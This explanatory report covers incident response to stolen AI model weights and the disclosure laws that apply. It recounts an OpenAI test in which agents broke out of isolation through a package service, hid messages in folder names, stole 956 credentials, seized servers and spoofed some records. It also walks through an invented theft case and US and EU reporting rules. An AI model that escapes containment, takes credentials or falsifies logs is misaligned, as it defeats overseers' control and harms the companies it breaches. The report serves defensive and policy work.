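After a company re-encrypts its files, a stolen copy still opens with the old key. If the thief took only an encrypted file, the company can protect the stolen copy by destroying every copy of the old key after re-encrypting, so that nobody can steal the key later. Before doing this, the company should record the hash of the old encrypted file so that investigators can still recognise it without the key.

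Once the intruder is out, investigators can calculate the most data that could have left by each route, using the volume test and the other methods described earlier. A rough estimate in the first week is more useful than an exact one after three months, because it determines whom the company may have to warn. Reviews after a day, a week and a month would suit most cases, followed by monthly reviews while the search is active and one every six months after it ends. New evidence should trigger a review ahead of schedule.

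### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how a response can fail even when the monitoring works. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they used Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet.

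An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for services that answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

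The agents' activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, and later that day they rebuilt the message board by hiding messages in folder names.

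The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. A single record with one owner would have listed the three observations together. Whoever approved the restart would then have known that agents had repeatedly found ways around the controls, though this might not have changed the decision.

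The alert that led to the full response came on 19 July, from unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. OpenAI's timeline shows what happened next, in UTC:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying server |
| 16:35 | Agents start a privileged program and try to open a copy of a server's disk; a second attempt soon succeeds |
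| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The agents did most of the serious damage to OpenAI's own network in the five and a half hours after the alert. Stopping the tests within two and a half hours of the alert would have ended them before the agents read the 956 entries.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data, still unaware that it was investigating the same break-in. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some credentials in its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response.

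### What OpenAI did with the weights

OpenAI's published accounts describe several stages in shutting down the main model and its relatives:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work using the model family has stopped and that they have locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it |
| 28 July | OpenAI announces that it has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access |
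| 29 July | Staff find another, little-used checkpoint from the family and shut it down |
| By 26 August | OpenAI has moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and begun changing the keys |

With a complete copy register, staff could have found the missed checkpoint on 23 July instead of 29 July by comparing the shutdown list with the list of checkpoints. It is unclear whether the "available copies" that OpenAI removed included backups.

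Those measures were sensible whether or not a copy had escaped. They stopped the model from running inside OpenAI and made another theft harder.

The technical report does not establish whether any weights got out, and neither do OpenAI's July post and updates. The company says that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but this statement does not cover weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions quarantining the main model's weights, but not whether a copy got out.

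Congress did not learn whether weights had left either. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and other members sent OpenAI 23 questions, including what data the models had kept and whether OpenAI knew that the main model could move to other servers. They did not ask directly whether weights had left. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar complained in a letter that the company had released no logs and had not explained what happened to the credentials and data the models took. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent further questions on 9 September, also without asking about weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent another 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October.

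The technical report contains leads that an investigator could follow. On 19 July, agents opened a copy of a worker server's disk. OpenAI gives no reason to think that the disk held weights, but an inventory of its contents would show whether it did. Agents also created connections in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet, so the traffic records for those connections are worth checking.

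Two other details affect how far investigators can trust the records. The 956 entries included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with what the tool recorded. At 17:11, before responders began stopping the tests, storage volumes that the agents had created were deleted. OpenAI does not say who or what deleted them, or whether the contents survived. Neither detail is a sign that weights left, so the departure status remains "not ruled out".

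### The changes OpenAI announced

In August, OpenAI said it was adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. Severity triggers will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan will also specify who can pause or end a test, isolate a system, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it published the plan.

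The most specific change is to how OpenAI handles alerts from software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

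This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real and let the run continue. It might also have helped on 19 July. Even if staff had used the full hour, they would have paused the activity at 13:03, well before the agents read the stored passwords. But the 19 July alert came from a different monitoring tool, so this holds only if OpenAI applies the same deadline to both tools. A 30-minute deadline would not have prevented the mistake in early July, when staff stopped the tests but restarted them too soon. The new rules on who approves a restart are more relevant to that mistake.

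A thirty-minute response is too slow to stop a theft of weights over a fast connection. A 62.5 GB compressed copy would take 50 seconds to transfer at ten gigabits per second. Weights therefore need a traffic limit or automatic block that works before anyone responds to an alert. OpenAI's plan includes tools to detect exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes, but it does not commit the company to a specific traffic limit.

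Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company under pressure to release a model may be tempted to relax such controls, which is a good reason to let someone outside the team that wants the results decide whether to restart training.

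### RAND's 2024 recommendations and what followed

RAND made its recommendations before the current generation of agents existed, so they are partly outdated. They dealt mainly with theft by outsiders and insiders, but several would also have made the July response easier.

| RAND's recommendation in 2024 | Later adoption |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies on a few controlled and monitored systems | The EU code of 2025 requires signatories to keep a registry of copies of unreleased weights. OpenAI moved the affected family to restricted storage after the July incident. |
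| Reduce the number of people with access to weights | Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to weights required authorisation from two people. OpenAI promised tighter access in August 2026 but gave no number. |
| Make it harder to extract weights through the systems that use them | Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025. OpenAI added network isolation and traffic checks in 2026. |
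| Have skilled outsiders attack the defences | OpenAI is building continuous tests in which its own models attack its systems. This does not replace an outside team. |
| Protect weights in use with confidential computing, which isolates data in memory from the rest of the machine | OpenAI's August plan does not include it. |

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses RAND's security levels to describe the protection it recommends for more capable models. Companies have therefore adopted RAND's terms faster than some of its measures. Their public plans do not show how fully any company has carried out these measures, and a company may have good reason to keep the details secret.

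A developer that runs capable agents near its weights needs both bandwidth controls like Anthropic's and a pause rule like OpenAI's. Anthropic's automatic blocking is fast enough to protect large files, while OpenAI's rule can catch an agent that is stealing passwords or attacking another company without moving much data. RAND also recommended programmes to detect insiders who might steal weights. OpenAI's August plan, written after an incident involving agents, does not address that threat.

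### When a copy cannot be recovered

An owner that cannot recover a stolen copy can still reduce the harm the copy does. Because the owner has the same model, it can find out what the stolen copy is capable of.

The assessment should use the model as a hostile holder would. Staff remove its refusals by fine-tuning, connect it to the best available harness and test it on the tasks that worry them most, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon. They should run the tests in an isolated environment to reduce the risk of another escape. They should also repeat the tests, because a better harness may allow the same weights to do things next year that they cannot do now.

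If the model is good at finding software flaws, the owner can run it on widely used programs and report what it finds to their developers. OpenAI did something similar in July when it reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped test the patches. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. Both measures would be useful after a theft of weights, though OpenAI did not take them in response to one. They cannot remove the risk, because the thief may use the copy to find different flaws, and some hospitals and factories take months to install a patch.

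The owner may also need to repair its service. Someone who has the weights can study them to find prompts that defeat the model's refusals, then try those prompts on the version that customers use. The weights may also contain passwords or private information from the training data. The owner should search for these, cancel any passwords that still work and consider replacing the public model sooner than planned.

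People at risk need warnings they can act on. A software developer needs the details of a flaw, and a customer whose private data was used to train the stolen model needs to know which data. A general announcement that a powerful model is missing would not help either much. It could also attract buyers, so private warnings should usually come first, unless the law or an immediate danger requires otherwise.

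Legal action works best against someone who can be found and has something to lose. A court order can shut down a commercial service that runs stolen weights, but it is unlikely to stop an anonymous thief or a foreign intelligence agency. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows an owner to seek damages and an order against further use. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can also order a seizure without warning the holder. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, so a well-kept copy register may be useful evidence. The owner generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

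How much of this the owner should do before confirming a theft depends on the consequences of being wrong. Reporting software flaws is worthwhile even if nobody took the weights. Replacing a public model is expensive, so the owner might wait for a sign that the weights were transferred, unless the model is especially dangerous.

### An invented case over 18 months

In this example, someone uses an engineer's password to enter a company's storage server. The server holds a 400 GB checkpoint, K. The company assumes that the smallest usable copy is a sixteenth of that size, or 25 GB. The company trained K from scratch, so no public model shares K's origin. The head of risk is the independent approver for every status after the first.

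| Date | Evidence | Departure | Whereabouts | Activity | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The engineer's account reads K's folder from an unknown address | Not ruled out | Blank | Blank | Duty security manager, provisionally |
| 4 March 2025 | All 14 registered copies are present with matching hashes | Not ruled out | Blank | Blank | Head of risk |
| 17 March 2025 | Logs show 31 GB going to an unfamiliar address two hours after the read | Suspected | Unlocated | Unknown | Head of risk |
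| 17 September 2025 | Six months of monitoring have found nothing | Suspected | Unlocated | Unknown | Head of risk |
| 4 November 2025 | An online service returns 6 of 20 planted answers | Suspected | Unlocated | Unknown | Head of risk |
| 9 December 2025 | Police find a rented server running a compressed model whose weights match K's | Confirmed | Copy 1 located; possible duplicates unlocated | Copy 1 observed running; possible duplicates unknown | Head of risk |
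| 10 December 2025 | Police switch off the server and take its drives | Confirmed | Copy 1 located; possible duplicates unlocated | Copy 1 shown to be inactive; possible duplicates unknown | Head of risk |
| 16 June 2026 | Police shred the drives after a trial, and a second examiner checks the serial numbers | Confirmed | Copy 1 verified destroyed; possible duplicates unlocated | Copy 1 shown to be inactive; possible duplicates unknown | Head of risk |
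| 3 September 2026 | Monitoring has found no other copy; the active search ends | Confirmed | Copy 1 verified destroyed; possible duplicates unlocated | Copy 1 shown to be inactive; possible duplicates unknown | Head of risk and outside auditor |

The count on 4 March found nothing missing, but this did not change the status because a count cannot detect copying. The 31 GB transfer found on 17 March was large enough to hold a usable copy, but nobody could read its encrypted contents. In the meantime, the company changed its keys, which protected its own copies but not any weights in the transfer.

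In November, the online service could have been forwarding its customers' prompts to the company. Investigators sent the service prompts containing random strings and searched the company's request logs for them. They found none, which made forwarding less likely, but the service might have reworded the prompts before passing them on. The status therefore stayed at "suspected" until police found the file.

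The company opened a separate record for another checkpoint, L, which was on the same storage server. Complete logs showed that the stolen account had never had permission to open L's folder and that nobody else had read it unexpectedly or copied the disk. The head of risk changed L's departure status to "ruled out" on 17 March, the same day K's became "suspected". When police found K in December, investigators checked the seized drives for L in case the earlier finding was wrong.

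The thief had K for nine months before the police arrived and could have made any number of copies in that time. The company's automatic checks of download sites and online services therefore continue after September 2026, and the next review is due on 3 March 2027. A new match to K's fingerprint would restart the active search before then.

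## Legal duties to report, and how to word a public statement

In the invented case of checkpoint K, the company suspected a theft for almost nine months before police found the copy. A company's duty to report in that position depends largely on where it does business. California and New York generally require a report only after a theft has injured somebody, while the EU's code of practice calls for one within five days.

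### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

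- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

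A theft of weights becomes reportable once it leads to an injury, even to one person, so the report comes too late to prevent that injury. The developer must also connect the injury to the theft, which may be impossible if nobody knows where the copy is or whether it is running. A report is therefore less likely to be required when the thief hides the copy well.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline falls to 24 hours and the report goes to the police or another suitable authority. Read literally, the shorter deadline does not cover a theft that is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

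New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of an incident almost word for word but allows only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That belief has to cover the whole incident, including the injury, so a well-founded suspicion that weights have left is not enough to start the 72 hours. Reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The state has already opened its online portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*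 (2026).

The legislature had first passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes it as covering the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt first, so a confirmed theft of a model that could help build a weapon would probably have qualified while a warning could still help.

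Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Illinois law adds independent audits.

A theft by the model itself might be reportable even if nobody is injured. The last item on California's list could cover an agent that falsifies logs to hide the copying of its own weights, but nobody knows how officials would apply it. Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July incident at OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR published its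 finding that agents had spoofed some of their records. That might not have changed Snow's answer, since the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a reporting threshold, but a poor reason to require an injury before stolen weights must be reported, because the theft can't be undone. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

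### The EU's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the definition does not mention weights.

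The voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code gives the exfiltration of weights, including self-exfiltration, as an example of such a breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the duty covers disruptions a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing, and the code treats breaches the same way, so proof isn't necessary.

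A signatory would be wise to report a theft of weights even if it has harmed nobody. The signatory might argue that such a theft is not a serious incident under the Act, so the code's deadlines do not apply, but the code's reference to stolen weights would then have little purpose. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open.

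Reporting carries less legal risk than a company might fear. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that the Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the AI Office. A developer that hasn't signed has no five-day deadline, but the Act still applies to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) said the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

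### Listed companies and federal bills

Companies with shares listed in the US have a separate duty to investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They can't unreasonably delay that decision. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Incidents include any unauthorised event that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on systems the company owns or uses, so a suspected theft can qualify even if the weights were on a hosting firm's servers.

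The theft of a leading model would probably be material to a company whose main product is that model, but the loss of an old checkpoint might not be to a much larger business. The SEC filing is public and must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of the incident, but it can omit technical details that would hamper the response. Banking groups asked the SEC to repeal the requirement in 2025, so a company should check the current text before relying on this description.

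Congress was considering broader rules in 2026. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills proposed in the House in July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes risky actions its developer did not intend, and officials could order the developer to shut the model down. The other bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Reuters mentions no duty in either bill to report stolen weights. In September, Mission Local wrote that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

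An order to shut down a model would not affect a stolen copy. Audits could be more useful, since an auditor could find gaps in the copy register or the logs before a theft.

### One case under each rule

Suppose the evidence about checkpoint K appeared on Monday 7 December 2026. Logs show 31 GB going from the storage server to an unfamiliar address, so the checkpoint's departure is "suspected" and its whereabouts are "unlocated". The company knows of no harm. It is large enough for all these laws to apply, does business in both states and the EU, and has shares listed in the US. The table also shows what would change if investigators confirmed the theft but still knew of no harm.

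| Rule | Departure suspected | Departure confirmed | Deadline and recipient when a report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | 15 days after discovery, to Cal OES |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No report | No report | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief, to DIGIT |
| EU code, for signatories | Report due if the suspicion is reasonable | Report due | Five days after becoming aware, to the AI Office |
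| EU AI Act, for other developers | Probably no report | Probably no report | Without undue delay, to the AI Office |
| SEC rule | Report due if the incident is material | Same test, which the incident is more likely to meet | Four business days after the decision that it is material, in a public filing |

A company that has signed the EU code would have to report the suspected theft to the AI Office by Saturday 12 December. If it decided on Wednesday 9 December that the incident was material, its SEC filing would be due on Tuesday 15 December, so the AI Office would learn of the suspected theft before investors did.

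In California and New York, confirming the theft does not create a duty to report unless there is an injury or the case fits another item on the list. If the company learned on 1 March 2027 that somebody had used the stolen model to injure a person, it would have to report this by 4 March in New York and by 16 March in California.

A company with no duty to report can still break the law by publishing a misleading statement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The RAISE Act will do the same from January, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For example, a company could break these rules by saying it has ruled out the theft of a dangerous model when its own record lists the theft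 as "not ruled out".

### Three statements that sound alike

When a company says it has **"no evidence that weights were taken,"** a reader can infer only that the company knows of nothing it regards as evidence. A company could truthfully say this whether it kept complete logs or none. Anthropic's statement that it had detected no wider breach in the Mythos case has the same weakness, because readers don't know what the company could have detected. Such a statement can also go out of date quickly. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models and later acknowledged an impact on some of them.

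**"We found none after searching these records for this period."** This wording is more useful because readers can see what the search covered. If a company says it searched its storage servers' outbound traffic logs for November, a specialist can ask about October, disk snapshots and portable drives. Readers may also infer that a large transfer through those servers in November is less likely than before, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to detect one.

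If a company says of a suspected theft, "We have ruled it out," readers may infer that it has proof covering every route out and the whole period of exposure, and they can reasonably ask what that proof is. "No weights were taken" is an equally strong claim and needs the same proof. A company that only thinks theft is very unlikely should say so.

A good statement also separates what the company observed from what it concluded. For the invented case, it might read:

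> On 3 December, someone used an employee's password to open a server folder containing one of our unreleased models. Two hours later, 31 GB of encrypted data went from that server to an address we do not recognise. We suspect the data included a copy of the model, but we have not confirmed this, and we do not know where any copy is. We have checked the server's network traffic and disk snapshots from 1 November to 7 December, but we kept no record of drives connected to it before 20 November. We have cancelled the password and changed the encryption keys. Customers do not need to do anything for now. An outside firm is reviewing our work, and we will publish an update by 7 January, or sooner if our conclusion changes.

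This statement gives readers the dates, the status, the limits of the search and when to expect the next update. It leaves out the address and how the intruder got the password, which investigators may need to keep secret. The company could give the results of its monitoring tests to an outside assessor rather than publish them, since publishing might show a thief which route to use next. If a later finding contradicts the statement, the company should correct it openly and leave the original online.

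### What Congress asked OpenAI

Questions from members of Congress show how much a general assurance can leave out. In the August letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they asked whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action by the models involved. If not, they asked why, and "on what basis do you assure that no comparable incident remains undiscovered?" They also asked how often models had crossed their authorised boundaries in the past year, how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed, and what it still did not know.

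Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had not answered the question about undiscovered incidents in its reply. A company that kept a case record like the one described earlier could answer that question largely from the record's evidence field.

The same letter objected that the reply did not name any law enforcement or government agency with which OpenAI had shared information. KQED had reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Both accounts can be true, but a statement naming the agencies and dates would have prevented the confusion.

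Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The letter cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These posts may have been less severe than the Hugging Face break-in, so they do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's July statement that it had so far identified no other activity as severe. But readers could have wrongly taken that statement to mean that nothing else had happened.

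Some of the August letter's requests went too far. It asked OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would guarantee the incident could not happen again, which no developer can honestly promise. It also asked the company to release the logs publicly, though they might contain working passwords or details of unpatched flaws. OpenAI could have answered many of the other questions without publishing that material.

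### When to disclose a theft

Early disclosure is most useful when other people can act on it. Customers can move their data, hosting firms can look for the stolen file, and other developers can check whether the same intruder reached them. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks after the first warning, and Hugging Face's announcement in July led OpenAI to contact it the next day.

Disclosure can also help the thief. In the original case of checkpoint K, investigators noticed in November that an online service was returning planted answers, and police found the server in December. An announcement in November might have led the operator to move the weights before police found the server. Early statements are more likely to be wrong, and customers may spend money responding to a theft that never happened. A detailed account of the intrusion can help other attackers if the company has not yet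 fixed the flaw.

These are good reasons for a short delay, but seldom for a long one. Once the company cancels a stolen password, the thief probably knows that someone has noticed. After that, secrecy mainly protects leads the thief doesn't know about, such as the planted answers. If the company is unsure, it can call the theft "suspected", and it can leave out details of the flaw. It may also want to delay to protect its share price or sales, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish that motive from a security concern.

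Someone outside the company should therefore approve any long delay. Under the SEC rule, for example, the US Attorney General can postpone a filing, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A developer could adopt a similar policy for weights. It would warn affected people as soon as it knows what they should do, and publish a statement within 30 days of classifying a departure as "suspected", unless the police or another authority asked in writing for a longer delay. This 30-day deadline is a suggestion, and no standard for AI weights requires it.

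Confidential reports to authorities reduce the conflict because officials can act before the public knows. An authority could warn other developers without naming the victim, or notice that two companies had lost data to the same address. It could also compare a company's later public statement with its private report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. California and New York exempt such reports from their public-records laws.

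Despite this protection, officials in both states may pass reports to other government bodies. The exemptions apply to reports of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover a voluntary report of a theft that has injured nobody. A company that wants to make such a report should first agree with officials on how they will handle the information.

Confidential reporting also leaves the public with little information. California is due to publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Even if no thefts are reported in a year, weights may have been stolen, because developers don't have to report most thefts that cause no injury. An empty annual report also wouldn't show whether developers were complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was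 unclear whether anyone was complying.
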